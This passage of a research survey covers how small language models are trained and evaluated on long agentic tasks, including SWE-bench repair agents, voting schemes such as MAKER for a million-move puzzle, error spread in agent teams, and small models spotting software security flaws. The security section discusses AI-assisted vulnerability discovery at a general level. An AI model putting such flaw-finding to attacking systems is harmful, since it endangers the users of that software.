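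In one problem, a function in the data library xarray altered the user's original data instead of a copy, because a second function returned the original object. An agent that could only search for text failed after 91 steps. Song and colleagues' agent, which had a tool that jumps to a function's definition, found and fixed the cause in 57 steps.

These tasks take many steps, and the trained 32B model averaged 111 turns per problem. If it could never repair a mistake, it would have to get about 99.6% of its steps right to reach its 61.4% success rate. More likely, it makes mistakes and corrects them when a test fails, which Rahman and colleagues found agents often do in software work.

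The benchmark also has serious flaws. In a February 2026 audit, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured coding ability well, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark and the news site The Decoder. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions.

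A high score may therefore partly reflect memorisation, and small differences between high scores mean little. Memorisation is less likely to explain a rise from 6.2% to 61.4%, because the untrained model evidently could not reproduce the repairs. But training could have made the model better at using repairs it had already seen.

### Training against size

In *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), Wang, Zhang and colleagues at the Chinese video company Kuaishou trained an 8-billion-parameter agent and compared it with other models on SWE-bench Verified. The scaffolds for DeepSWE and Qwen3-Coder come from Song and colleagues, who list the same scores for both models.

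| Model | Total parameters | Scaffold | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | mini-swe-agent-plus | 9.8 |
| Klear-AgentForge-8B | 8 billion | mini-swe-agent-plus | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | not given | 23.0 |
| DeepSWE-32B | 32 billion | OpenHands | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 30 billion | OpenHands | 51.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | undisclosed | Anthropic's own | 72.7 |

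DeepSWE is Qwen3-32B after reinforcement learning on software repairs, so its 19-point lead over Qwen3-32B comes mostly from training. The 8B agent also beat the untrained 32B model. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B scored 34 points higher than the general-purpose Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has the same number of total and active parameters and scored at most 17.6% in the Kuaishou team's runs. A different scaffold could explain some of that gap but probably not all of it, since changing the scaffold changed Qwen3.5-9B's score on command-line tasks by about 20 points.

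The scaffold also affects the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 67.0% in mini-swe-agent-plus. That score narrows its lead over the trained 8B agent from 33 points to 28. Scores for the untrained models are even less certain. *Klear-AgentForge* labels Qwen3-32B's 23.0% as a thinking-mode score in one table and a non-thinking score in another. *daVinci-Agency* (2026), a paper on training with longer tasks, measured 29.8% for the same model.

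The Kuaishou team gave an 8B and a 32B model the same training on recorded runs to separate the effect of size from that of training. The 8B model's score rose from 8.0% to 38.2%, and the 32B model's from 23.0% to 55.2%. The larger model gained slightly more in percentage points, widening the gap between them from 15 to 17 points. The team concluded that the smaller model gained more, which is true only relative to each model's starting score.

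Training can also help more on long tasks than on short ones. The 8B agent's final version scored about 30 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than Qwen3-8B in thinking mode. On Aider Polyglot, the set of short exercises that Inbar used to test little-coder, it gained 16.5 points, from 17.3% to 33.8%. These results are evidence that small models can improve on long tasks as well as short ones. They don't show that long tasks respond better to training in general, because the training data covered both kinds of work in unequal amounts.

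### How developers train an agent

Training usually begins with recorded trajectories, which are complete logs of an agent's reasoning, actions and the results. Song and colleagues had two large open models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, attempt thousands of repair problems between 3 and 12 times each. They discarded failed runs and any longer than 100 turns or 80,000 tokens. They also dropped problems that the models always or never solved.

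The small model then learned to predict what the large models wrote and did at each turn, but not the tools' output, which the environment supplies. Training on about 60,000 examples raised the 32B model's score from 6.2% to 57.8%, with little gain after the first 48,000. Without the filter for difficulty, the model reached only 54.2%.

A small model trained by copying successful runs doesn't learn from the consequences of its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning addresses this by having the model work in live environments. For each problem, the model makes four attempts in separate copies of the project. After each attempt, the software runs the tests and assigns a score of 1 if they all pass and 0 if not. Training makes the model's choices in an attempt more likely if that attempt scored above the average of the other three, and less likely if it scored below.

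Early in this stage, about 20% of attempts ran out of turns or tokens before the model submitted anything. It had often kept writing and rewriting tests. About 24% of these unfinished attempts already contained a working repair. Song and colleagues therefore had the software submit the current code automatically and gave half the usual reward if it worked. When they instead excluded unfinished attempts from training, as DeepSWE's developers had recommended, performance collapsed.

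Reinforcement learning raised the 32B model's score by 3.6 points and a 4B model's by 5.8 points, to 33.4%. Both gains are much smaller than the gain from training on recorded runs. After reinforcement learning, the 32B model also used more turns, running tests and revising its code more often.

Skill at long reasoning did not automatically carry over to agentic tasks. The Kuaishou team applied its agent training to an 8B model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The model's scores fell almost to zero on nearly every benchmark because it reasoned for so long before calling a tool that it used up its 64,000 tokens. A small model can therefore do well on competition mathematics and still need different training to work as an agent.

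### Training on longer chains of work

Most training problems for repair agents end after one repair, but real projects develop through a series of changes. Programmers submit each change as a pull request, a set of edits that others review before accepting. A later pull request may extend an earlier one or fix a bug it introduced.

*daVinci-Agency* turns such series into training tasks of up to five linked requests. The agent works through them in order, and its code carries over from each stage to the next, so an early mistake can cause problems later. GLM-4.6 produced the example runs and graded them against the programmers' real changes. The final set contains only 239 runs, which average 85,000 tokens and 116 tool calls.

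| Model | SWE-bench Verified, before (%) | After (%) | Toolathlon, before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.8 | 31.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.2 | 26.2 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 60.8 | 63.2 | 15.7 | 23.1 |

On Toolathlon, whose long tasks involve many different applications, the large GLM-4.6 gained 7.4 points, while the two small Qwen models each gained less than 2. The small models' scores were low, and their gains amount to one or two extra tasks. Training on long chains may therefore help more when a model can already complete some long tasks. GLM-4.6 may also have gained more because it learned from its own runs, whereas the Qwen models had to imitate a different model, and 239 examples may be too few for that.

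The evidence that the links between pull requests matter is weaker than it looks. Training GLM-4.6 on 2,786 single pull requests cut its SWE-bench score from 60.8% to 16.6%, which the paper attributes to the missing connections between stages. But other teams have greatly improved scores by training on isolated repairs, so a fall this steep suggests the single-request data had another problem. A better comparison used the same kind of chain at two lengths. Completing chains that earlier runs had left unfinished lengthened the average run from 59,000 to 85,000 tokens and improved scores by up to 8% in relative terms.

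Training on larger and more varied sets of shorter runs remains the more established approach. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B averaged 44.8% across seven agentic benchmarks after training on 100,000 examples, compared with 40.9% for the best earlier model trained on openly available data.

### What repeated attempts add

After training, an agent can attempt each problem several times, as in best-of-N sampling for mathematics, and a verifier can choose which repair to submit. In March 2025, *Thinking Longer, Not Larger* reported 46% on SWE-bench Verified for a 32B model with search and reward models. Several newer systems score higher. The scores below come from Song and colleagues and from the Kuaishou team. Song and colleagues took the scores for rival systems from the original reports.

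| System | Attempts | One attempt (%) | With selection (%) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-AgentForge-8B | 8 | 39.4 | 45.2 | 5.8 |
| R2E-Gym-32B | 16 | 34.4 | 49.4 | 15.0 |
| Skywork-SWE-32B | 8 | 38.0 | 47.0 | 9.0 |
| DeepSWE-32B | 16 | 42.2 | 59.0 | 16.8 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 16 | 52.6 | 58.8 | 6.2 |
| SWE-Master-32B, recorded runs only | 8 | 57.8 | 70.2 | 12.4 |
| SWE-Master-32B, with reinforcement learning | 8 | 61.4 | 70.8 | 9.4 |

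These gains of 6 to 17 points contradict the strongest sceptical view, that extra computation helps only on short problems. Some are as large as the 14 points that search added for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500.

SWE-Master-32B's attempts tend to fail on the same problems. If each attempt had an independent 61.4% chance of solving any problem, at least one of eight attempts would succeed on more than 99.9% of problems, but at least one succeeded on only 76.2%. As in mathematics, more attempts help only with problems that the model sometimes solves.

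The verifier gained 9.4 of the 14.8 points available from eight attempts. Song and colleagues trained this language model on real test results. It reads a repair, the changed files and the test cases, then writes a predicted test report. It does this three times and averages the predicted results. Its predictions were right either 72% or 78% of the time, since the paper's text and table give different figures.

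The test cases appear to be the ones used to grade the benchmark. Someone fixing a new bug wouldn't have those tests, so part of the gain might disappear in ordinary use. Someone who did have them could simply run them, provided that running the code was safe and took little compute.

### Why long runs are hard to compare

A majority vote can find the answer to a mathematics problem because correct attempts end in the same number, but two correct software repairs may change different files and share no lines of code, so a verifier has to judge whether each would work. The evidence is in a long record of searches, error messages and abandoned ideas. The agents that Li and colleagues tested also had trouble judging attempts, a problem that *TEX* (2026), a paper on agents that write software tests, calls a verification gap.

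The Kuaishou team tried several ways of choosing among its 8B agent's attempts. Asking a model to compare attempts worked fairly well with two candidates but less well with more, and using a 32B model as the judge helped little. The best method picked the attempt in which the agent had been most confident, as measured by the probabilities it gave to possible next tokens. Even that method did clearly worse than always choosing a successful attempt when one existed.

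More attempts can also fail to help a stronger small agent. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) tested verifiers that choose among runs by Qwen3.6-27B. Going from four attempts to eight raised the score from 66.2% to 67.6% with one verifier but lowered it slightly with another, from 64.4% to 64.2%.

Long runs also take a lot of computation, because each candidate may need a hundred tool calls in its own copy of the project. To avoid completing runs that are likely to fail, *SWE-TRACE* (2026) describes a verifier that scores possible actions while the agent is working and drops the weak ones early. This resembles the use of beam search in mathematics.

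Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding*, make complete runs easier to compare by shortening them:

1. The agent makes 16 attempts, each in a fresh environment.
2. The model condenses each attempt into a short summary of its main ideas, progress and failures.
3. The model compares the summaries in pairs, with eight votes on each pair, and the winners go on to the next round.
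4. When four summaries remain, the agent reads them and makes 16 new attempts.
5. A second tournament chooses one of the new attempts as the final result.

Comparing summaries worked better than comparing full records, and pairs worked better than larger groups. But *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) found that comparing a whole list of results at once worked best, so the right format may depend on the task and the model.

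### Large models gain too

Kim and colleagues tested their method only on leading closed models. Its gains show how far a larger model could match a small model's progress from repeated attempts by using repeated attempts too.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, one attempt (%) | Full method (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.0, one attempt (%) | Full method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.9 | 77.6 | 47.0 | 59.1 |
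| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3 | 76.6 | 52.5 | 64.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.4 | 75.6 | 40.6 | 56.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.8 | 76.0 | 37.9 | 48.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.4 | 69.8 | 31.3 | 38.6 |

GPT-5 started from the same SWE-bench score as SWE-Master-32B and gained about a point less from repeated attempts. It made 32 attempts in total, compared with the small model's eight, but had no specially trained verifier and no access to test cases when choosing among them. On this benchmark, a well-trained small agent can evidently gain about as much from repeated attempts as a leading model from 2025.

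On Terminal-Bench, the two models with the lowest starting scores gained the least. GPT-5 gained 7.3 points, while the three models with the highest starting scores gained between 12 and 16. If that pattern extends to small models, giving every model the same method would widen the gap between weaker and stronger models on command-line tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the stronger models had less room to improve, especially since some of its tests reject correct solutions.

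Most of the second round's success came on problems the agent could already solve. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 99.2% of its new SWE-bench attempts when all four summaries it was given described successful repairs, and in 0.1% when none did. Easy problems would produce both successful summaries and successful new attempts, though Kim and colleagues take the pattern as evidence that good summaries cause good results. Selecting summaries did help in a better test on 100 problems, where Claude Sonnet 4.5's average rose from 69.9% to 75.1% with four random summaries and to 78.1% with four selected ones.

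### Larger token budgets

Stronger models might also make better use of one long run. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six leading models released between May 2025 and March 2026, with budgets of up to 30 million tokens per run. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. A test with a small budget can therefore understate how far ahead a new model is.

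However, raising token budgets that were already large helped little on software tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, going from 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points on average. On Terminal-Bench, going from about 7 million to 10 million added 1.3 points. Scores on research-level mathematics problems rose about 12 points with a tenfold increase, though the usual budget for those problems was only 1 million tokens.

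Letting a model submit again helped more, adding 14.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 10.4 on Terminal-Bench. These figures count a run as successful if any submission was correct. In half of the runs, the software told the model whether each submission was right, which a user often couldn't do. Without that feedback, the models still gained 12.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro. They tended to keep a correct solution once they found one, so a user could take the last submission.

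McFadyen and colleagues tested no small models, and evidence about small models is limited. *When Agents Slow Down* measured how agents improved as they used between 100,000 and 100 million tokens. After an early phase, each tenfold increase in tokens brought no more improvement than the one before, and usually less. Four sizes of Qwen3.5 showed the same general pattern, though they didn't necessarily reach similar scores. Beyond a certain point, starting new attempts helped more than continuing an old one.

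SWE-Master-32B also improved when Song and colleagues raised its turn limit from 25 to 150, though it gained little after 125. The extra turns helped more after reinforcement learning, which suggests that a model's ability to use many turns depends partly on training.

### Recent scores of small open models

Qwen3.6-27B scored 67.6% on SWE-bench Verified with the better verifier and eight attempts, one of the highest recent scores for a small model. NVIDIA's much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra reached 61.6% in the same experiment. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.9% with a single attempt in Kim and colleagues' experiments, which also used the mini-SWE-agent scaffold. Song and colleagues report that gpt-oss-20b scored 60.7% in OpenAI's own scaffold.

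The trained SWE-Master-32B also scores close to large open models when they all use its scaffold. It solved 61.4% of the problems, compared with 66.2% for GLM-4.7 and 68.4% for MiniMax-M2.1. Those two models score about 74% in their developers' own scaffolds, so comparing the published scores would make the gap look two to three times as large.

Small models are further behind on command-line work. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 24.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with little-coder, about half of Claude Opus 4.5's score for one attempt, though the scaffolds and hardware differed. Terminal-Bench has since reached version 4.0, which corrects some tasks, adjusts the time and memory allowed, and drops tasks that no longer distinguish between the best agents. Scores on the older version are therefore a poor measure of how far small models trail the newest models.

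The gap may be smaller on SWE-bench Verified because there are many similar problems to train on. Developers can turn public Python projects into thousands of repair tasks with automatic tests, while command-line tasks cover many more kinds of work. The leaked problems and faulty tests could also make the gap look smaller than it is.

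## A million-move puzzle solved by splitting and voting

Complete software repairs are hard to vote on, but voting after every step can work if each step is small and has one right answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used this approach with gpt-4.1-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, to solve a puzzle of 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. This result is the strongest counterexample to the claim that cheap models can't complete long tasks.

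The puzzle is Towers of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with D disks takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. In earlier tests, leading models working alone were reliable only up to five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which take just over a million.

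OpenAI has not disclosed the size of gpt-4.1-mini, so it may not be a small model by the definition used here. The researchers tested models on a sample of moves and projected that gpt-oss-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters, would be the cheapest model for the whole puzzle. They used gpt-4.1-mini instead because its hosting service was more reliable. A small model could therefore probably have solved the whole puzzle, but none has been shown to do so.

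### One move per call

The system, called MAKER, has three parts:

1. Each call to the model covers a single move. The prompt gives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, which go into a fresh prompt for the next call. It sees nothing of the history before that.
2. Several calls attempt the same move, and each reply is a vote for its exact move and position. Sampling continues until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. The researchers set k to 3.
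3. The software discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format, for example by listing a disk twice, and samples another.

The strategy makes each move simple. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk.

Long replies were a sign of confusion. The error rate was about one in a thousand for short replies and about one in ten for replies of more than about 700 tokens. In one long reply, the model treated moving disk 2 as legal even though disk 1 was on top of it. It counted three legal moves when the strategy allowed for only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of tokens.

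Little-coder repairs malformed tool calls, but MAKER discards malformed replies and tries again. The reasoning behind a malformed reply is often wrong too, and a new attempt takes only one short call. When Meyerson and colleagues repaired the format instead, more moves had wrong answers in both of their first two votes.

### How large a lead is needed

Suppose each attempt at a move is right with probability p, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong attempts agree. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k. Swapping every right vote for a wrong one, and the reverse, gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by k. The swapped sequence is ((1 − p)/p)^k times as likely. The right answer therefore wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k), and the chance of getting all s moves right is:

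(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

If the model gets 99% of moves right, requiring a three-vote lead leaves about one wrong move in 970,000. The puzzle has slightly more moves than that, so the chance of a perfect run is only about 34%. A four-vote lead reduces errors to one in 96 million moves, which raises the chance to about 99%. Without voting, the chance is practically zero.

| Required lead (k) | 90% accuracy per attempt | 99% accuracy | 99.9% accuracy |
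|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0% | about 0% | 35% |
| 3 | about 0% | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | about 0% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 6 | 14% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At 99% accuracy, raising the required lead by one vote makes wrong moves about 99 times rarer, so the system can handle a task about 99 times as long with the same chance of success. The votes needed per move therefore grow only with the logarithm of the task's length. With a required lead of four, a move takes about 4.1 votes on average, or 4.3 million for the whole puzzle.

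Voting becomes very expensive if each call covers too many moves. At 99% accuracy per move, a call that makes 1,000 moves gets them all right about once in 23,000 attempts, and the wrong attempts almost never match one another. In the paper's cost formula, putting m moves in each call multiplies the cost by 1/p^(m − 1) for a given lead, where p is the accuracy per move. At 99% accuracy, that factor is 1.09 for 10 moves, 2.7 for 100 and about 23,000 for 1,000. The task therefore doesn't have to be split into single moves. Calls of ten moves might even be cheaper, since the formula leaves out the savings from sending fewer prompts, but it also assumes that accuracy doesn't fall within a call.

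### When the wrong answer wins

As with majority votes in mathematics, voting on a move increases errors when a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, and one such move can ruin a run of a million easy ones. For example, if 40% of attempts at a move are right and the rest agree on one wrong answer, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of choosing the right move from 40% to 23%, and a lead of ten lowers it to 2%.

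To check whether errors recur on the same moves, Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 sampled moves. No move was wrong both times. But at an error rate near one in a thousand, each run would contain only about ten errors, so this check could easily miss a few unusually hard moves.

The full puzzle contained at least one, where the right answer won after 18 votes. In the wrong attempts that the paper prints, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end and mistook disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk. It then moved disk 13 onto that peg, where the top disk was actually disk 2. A few lines of code could have rejected the illegal move, but the researchers wanted to test the model without tools.

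In a different puzzle, such moves stopped the method after fewer than 200 steps. Pushkin and Abbé (*LEAD*, 2026) tested it on Checkers Jumping, in which n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a single row. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini the strategy, used a fresh prompt for each move, and accepted a move once it led by three votes. The model solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with 11 checkers per side (143 moves), but in only 16% with 12 (168 moves). It got most moves right almost every time, but got a few wrong more than half the time.

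On two of the hardest moves, the usual mistake was dropping one checker when copying a long row of identical ones. The disks in Towers of Hanoi have different numbers, which makes them easier to copy, and Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might help. They also left out MAKER's format check, which rejects any position with a missing disk. A similar count of the checkers would have caught this mistake, so the full method might have done considerably better.

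Their own solution varies what the model sees. If the first attempts at a move disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead, once from the current position and once from the previous one. Its predictions for the disputed move become the votes. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of runs with 13 checkers per side, using four to five times as many tokens as ordinary voting. When every prediction started from the current position, it solved none.

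Shared errors also limit how much extra votes help. According to *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, N attempts whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above 3.3. Giving each attempt a different reasoning strategy did not solve the problem in that study.

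Using several models may help on some tasks. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models struggled with mostly different moves. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

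### Why voting did little for the running sum

Sinha and colleagues had little success when they tried voting on the running sum. Every attempt at a turn followed the same conversation, including any earlier mistakes, whereas each attempt in MAKER received only the position that won the previous vote. MAKER's model also wrote out its reasoning before each move, while Gemma 3 12B answered directly.

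The running sum could be set up as in MAKER, with each prompt containing the dictionary, the last accepted total and the next word. Neither team tested this, but voting would probably help much more with that setup.

### Where the plan comes from

The researchers supplied both the strategy and the definition of a step in the Hanoi experiment, so it is evidence that a cheap model can carry out a very long plan, but not that it can make one. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a post from the company where most of the researchers work, describes planning and generating ideas as the next step.

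Meyerson and colleagues ran a small first test on multiplication. In their system, gpt-4.1-mini split each problem into two simpler ones, split those again, and combined the answers, with votes on the splits and the results. The system solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. But the software capped the number of splits, and there are well-known ways to divide up multiplication.

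Small models did much worse at splitting up unfamiliar programming problems. In *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026), models had to work out a program from examples of its inputs and outputs, in a special-purpose language they had not been trained on. Llama-3.1-8B solved 5 of 200 problems directly and 15 when it first split each one by predicting intermediate goals. The best of the three models, with 14 billion parameters, solved 20.

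### Errors that spread between agents

Dividing a task among agents can also create errors. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes how an agent typically accepts another agent's flawed result as a valid starting point, where a human colleague might question it. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that planting one small error in a group of collaborating agents led to widespread failure. A filter on the agents' messages kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

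*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. By its measure, errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and the system combined their results without checking them, and 4.4-fold when a central coordinator checked the results. The best team design outperformed a single agent by 80.8% on a financial analysis task, but every team design did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on a sequential planning task.

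Towers of Hanoi is also sequential, but MAKER differs from these teams in three ways. Each of its agents receives the complete position, so they don't summarise their work for one another. The agents also follow an existing plan. Finally, MAKER makes at least three calls for every move, whereas Kim, Gu and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total computation, which left less for each agent in a team.

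Team designs may fail less if developers can find the weak points in advance. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how individual agents respond to errors in their input to predict how errors would spread through a system. Across three Qwen models and six team designs, the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with what happened, compared with 0.47 for a direct statistical fit. Developers could use such predictions to add votes or checks where they would help most.

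### Real tasks that fit the method

MAKER works when someone can define the steps in advance, the information for each step fits in a short prompt, and the right answer is the most common one. These are judgements about how well some of the tasks discussed so far meet those conditions:

| Task | Steps known in advance | Short prompt is enough | Attempts are easy to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towers of Hanoi | Yes | Yes | Yes |
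| Running sum | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Entering receipts in a ledger | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Chores in simulated apps | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Repairing a software repository | No | Rarely | Rarely |

Entering 5,000 receipts would suit the method well. At 99% accuracy, a model making one attempt at each would get about 50 wrong. If an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, the formula gives a 99.5% chance of no errors. But if a smudge makes a 3 look like an 8, every attempt may misread it the same way. The wrong number would then win the vote, and only a separate check, such as comparing against the bank's total, would reveal the mistake.

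Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), who work for the agent-software company Lyzr, applied a similar design to financial documents, contracts and customer-support requests in *The Six Sigma Agent*. They report 3.4 errors per million actions, which they describe as a 14,700-fold improvement over a single agent. Dividing the 5% error rate in their theoretical example by 3.4 per million gives the same ratio, so they may have projected the improvement instead of counting actual errors. Their calculation also assumes that models rarely give the same wrong answer, which was false for the questions on Colombian law.

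A reliable checker can replace the vote. *LeanFlow* (2026) tested agents on translating mathematical texts into Lean, a language in which a program can check every proof. One version kept a queue of files and statements still to be proved and gave the agent one piece at a time. Kimi-K2.6, a large open model, finished two projects with the queue in 1,043 and 1,278 calls. Without the queue, it used up its limit of 2,000 calls on both. GPT-5.5 finished with or without the queue, so dividing the work helped the weaker model more. Every run began from a reviewed outline, and the comparison included no small models.

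Software projects are harder to divide because a change in one file can affect many others. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes a workflow in which a main agent gives small, bounded tasks to new agents that start without the context left by earlier ones. This limits how far mistakes spread through the context, but the main agent still has to choose the tasks and decide what information each new agent needs. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) found that delegating tends to help when the parts of a task are loosely connected, while a single agent often does better when they are closely connected. Adding more agents or more levels of delegation did not reliably help.

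App chores depend even more on planning, which was a leading cause of failure in the AppWorld experiment. The number of steps isn't clear until the agent has read the messages and found out who paid for dinner. Voting could still help with single decisions, such as which friend to pay, if the software delayed the payment until after the vote. It would not help if the agent never checked who had paid.

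When someone can specify every step exactly, an ordinary program is usually better than a million calls to a model, and a few lines of code can solve Towers of Hanoi. Splitting and voting is most useful for long, routine work where each step requires some reading or judgement but still has one right answer, such as sorting a large archive of letters by subject under fixed rules.

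## Cyber tasks: short exercises and simulated network attacks

Cybersecurity has both short and long tasks that call for related skills. A search for security flaws can be split into short tasks, because software can send each file of code to a model separately. An attack on a company's network can't be split this way, because each stage needs the access gained in an earlier one. Small models have done well on some of the short tasks. The open models that government institutes have tested on long attacks are all much larger, so those results are only indirect evidence about small models.

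### Recognising a flaw in isolated code

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations, had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. Its main example was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system. The security company AISLE gave eight cheaper models the faulty function, with some background on what it does, and asked them to look for security problems. AISLE's founder, Fort, reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight recognised the flaw in a single reply, without any tools.

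Three of the eight models are small by total parameters: Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b, which has 20 billion parameters, 3.6 billion of them active. Another three, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, are open but larger, with between 120 billion and about a trillion parameters. The last two, Codestral 2508 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, are commercial models of undisclosed size.

The small models did worse on a subtler flaw that had gone unnoticed in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Gpt-oss-120b worked out the whole problem in one reply, but none of the three small models did, and Qwen3-32B called the code robust. Gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion parameters for each token, not many more than gpt-oss-20b. Its total size may therefore have mattered, though one example can't establish that.

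The ranking changed again when AISLE showed models a harmless program that looks vulnerable. Gpt-oss-20b correctly judged it safe, while gpt-oss-120b and many larger closed models wrongly called it vulnerable. Fort calls this uneven pattern a jagged frontier. But the program comes from a public benchmark that large models had almost certainly seen in training, and Anthropic's newer models now pass the test.

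### False alarms

After Fort published these results, a reader named Chase Brower gave gpt-oss-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. AISLE then ran most of the models three times on each version. Gpt-oss-20b called the function vulnerable in all six runs, so its verdict did not distinguish the flawed version from the repaired one. It had correctly explained the real error in the flawed version rather than just giving a generic warning, but it invented an error in the repaired version.

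False alarms matter because most code is safe. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and 10 of them contain a serious flaw. A model that catches all 10 but also flags safe functions a third of the time, as Qwen3-32B did with the repaired one, would produce 3,330 false reports, and only about one report in 330 would be right. Ordinary safe code probably causes fewer false alarms than recently repaired code, but even a 1% rate would produce ten false reports for every true one.

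One objection to AISLE's test is that AISLE chose the code for the models to examine, which is much of the work. The core of FreeBSD has about 7.5 million lines, and AISLE knew which function to isolate because Anthropic had already published the flaw. Some prompts also hinted at what to look for. Fort accepts that the scores are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search, but argues that a well-designed scaffold would narrow down the code in much the same way.

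Recognising a flaw is also easier than turning it into a working attack. AISLE told the models which protections were missing before asking them about that step. None reproduced Mythos's solution to the hardest part. Several suggested alternatives, which AISLE did not test.

### Scanning whole files

AISLE next built a simple scanner to test whether cheap models could find flaws without someone isolating the code first. As Fort explains in *System Over Model*, the scanner has a model describe each file, look for flaws in it, and then review each suspected flaw several times. During the reviews, the software can search the rest of the program for relevant text. The model never runs code or decides which file to read next.

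Fort tested the scanner on the whole 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw. The table compares those results with the earlier ones for the isolated function.

| Model | Isolated function: found the flaw | Isolated function: accepted the repair | Scanner: found the flaw | Scanner: accepted the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
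| gpt-oss-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

With gpt-oss-20b, the scanner missed the flaw once but raised no false alarms about it, a clear improvement for a small model. Qwen3-32B showed no such improvement. Each test was run only three times, and the scanner also faced an easier standard, because false reports about other parts of the file would not have counted against it.

AISLE used gpt-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest closed model at the time, to scan all of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of reports passed the scanner's own reviews. AISLE's staff then used coding assistants to examine the 30 to 40 reports that the scanner rated highest, and several were real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one of them. Another appears to have been in the code for about 26 years, though the FreeBSD team had not yet judged how serious it was.

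When Fort gave other models the file containing the 26-year-old bug, gpt-oss-20b found it in all three runs and Qwen3-32B in two of three. A small open model could therefore probably have found the bug in a full scan, although someone would still have had to pick it out from the false reports. The scanner did much worse on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It reliably found only a handful of the flaws that AISLE had reported there, and Fort expects it to miss most complex logical errors.

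Scanning FreeBSD is a lot of work but a poor example of a long-horizon task, because it consists of 35,000 separate jobs that take about a minute each, and a mistake in one file doesn't affect the next. That makes it a good fit for cheap models. All of AISLE's scanning and testing that weekend cost less than $100 in model fees.

AISLE has a commercial interest in these conclusions. It sells a security system that can use models from different developers, so it benefits if customers believe the system matters more than the model. It did publish the models' replies and the scanner's code, so others can check the work.

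### Practice exercises with a hidden answer

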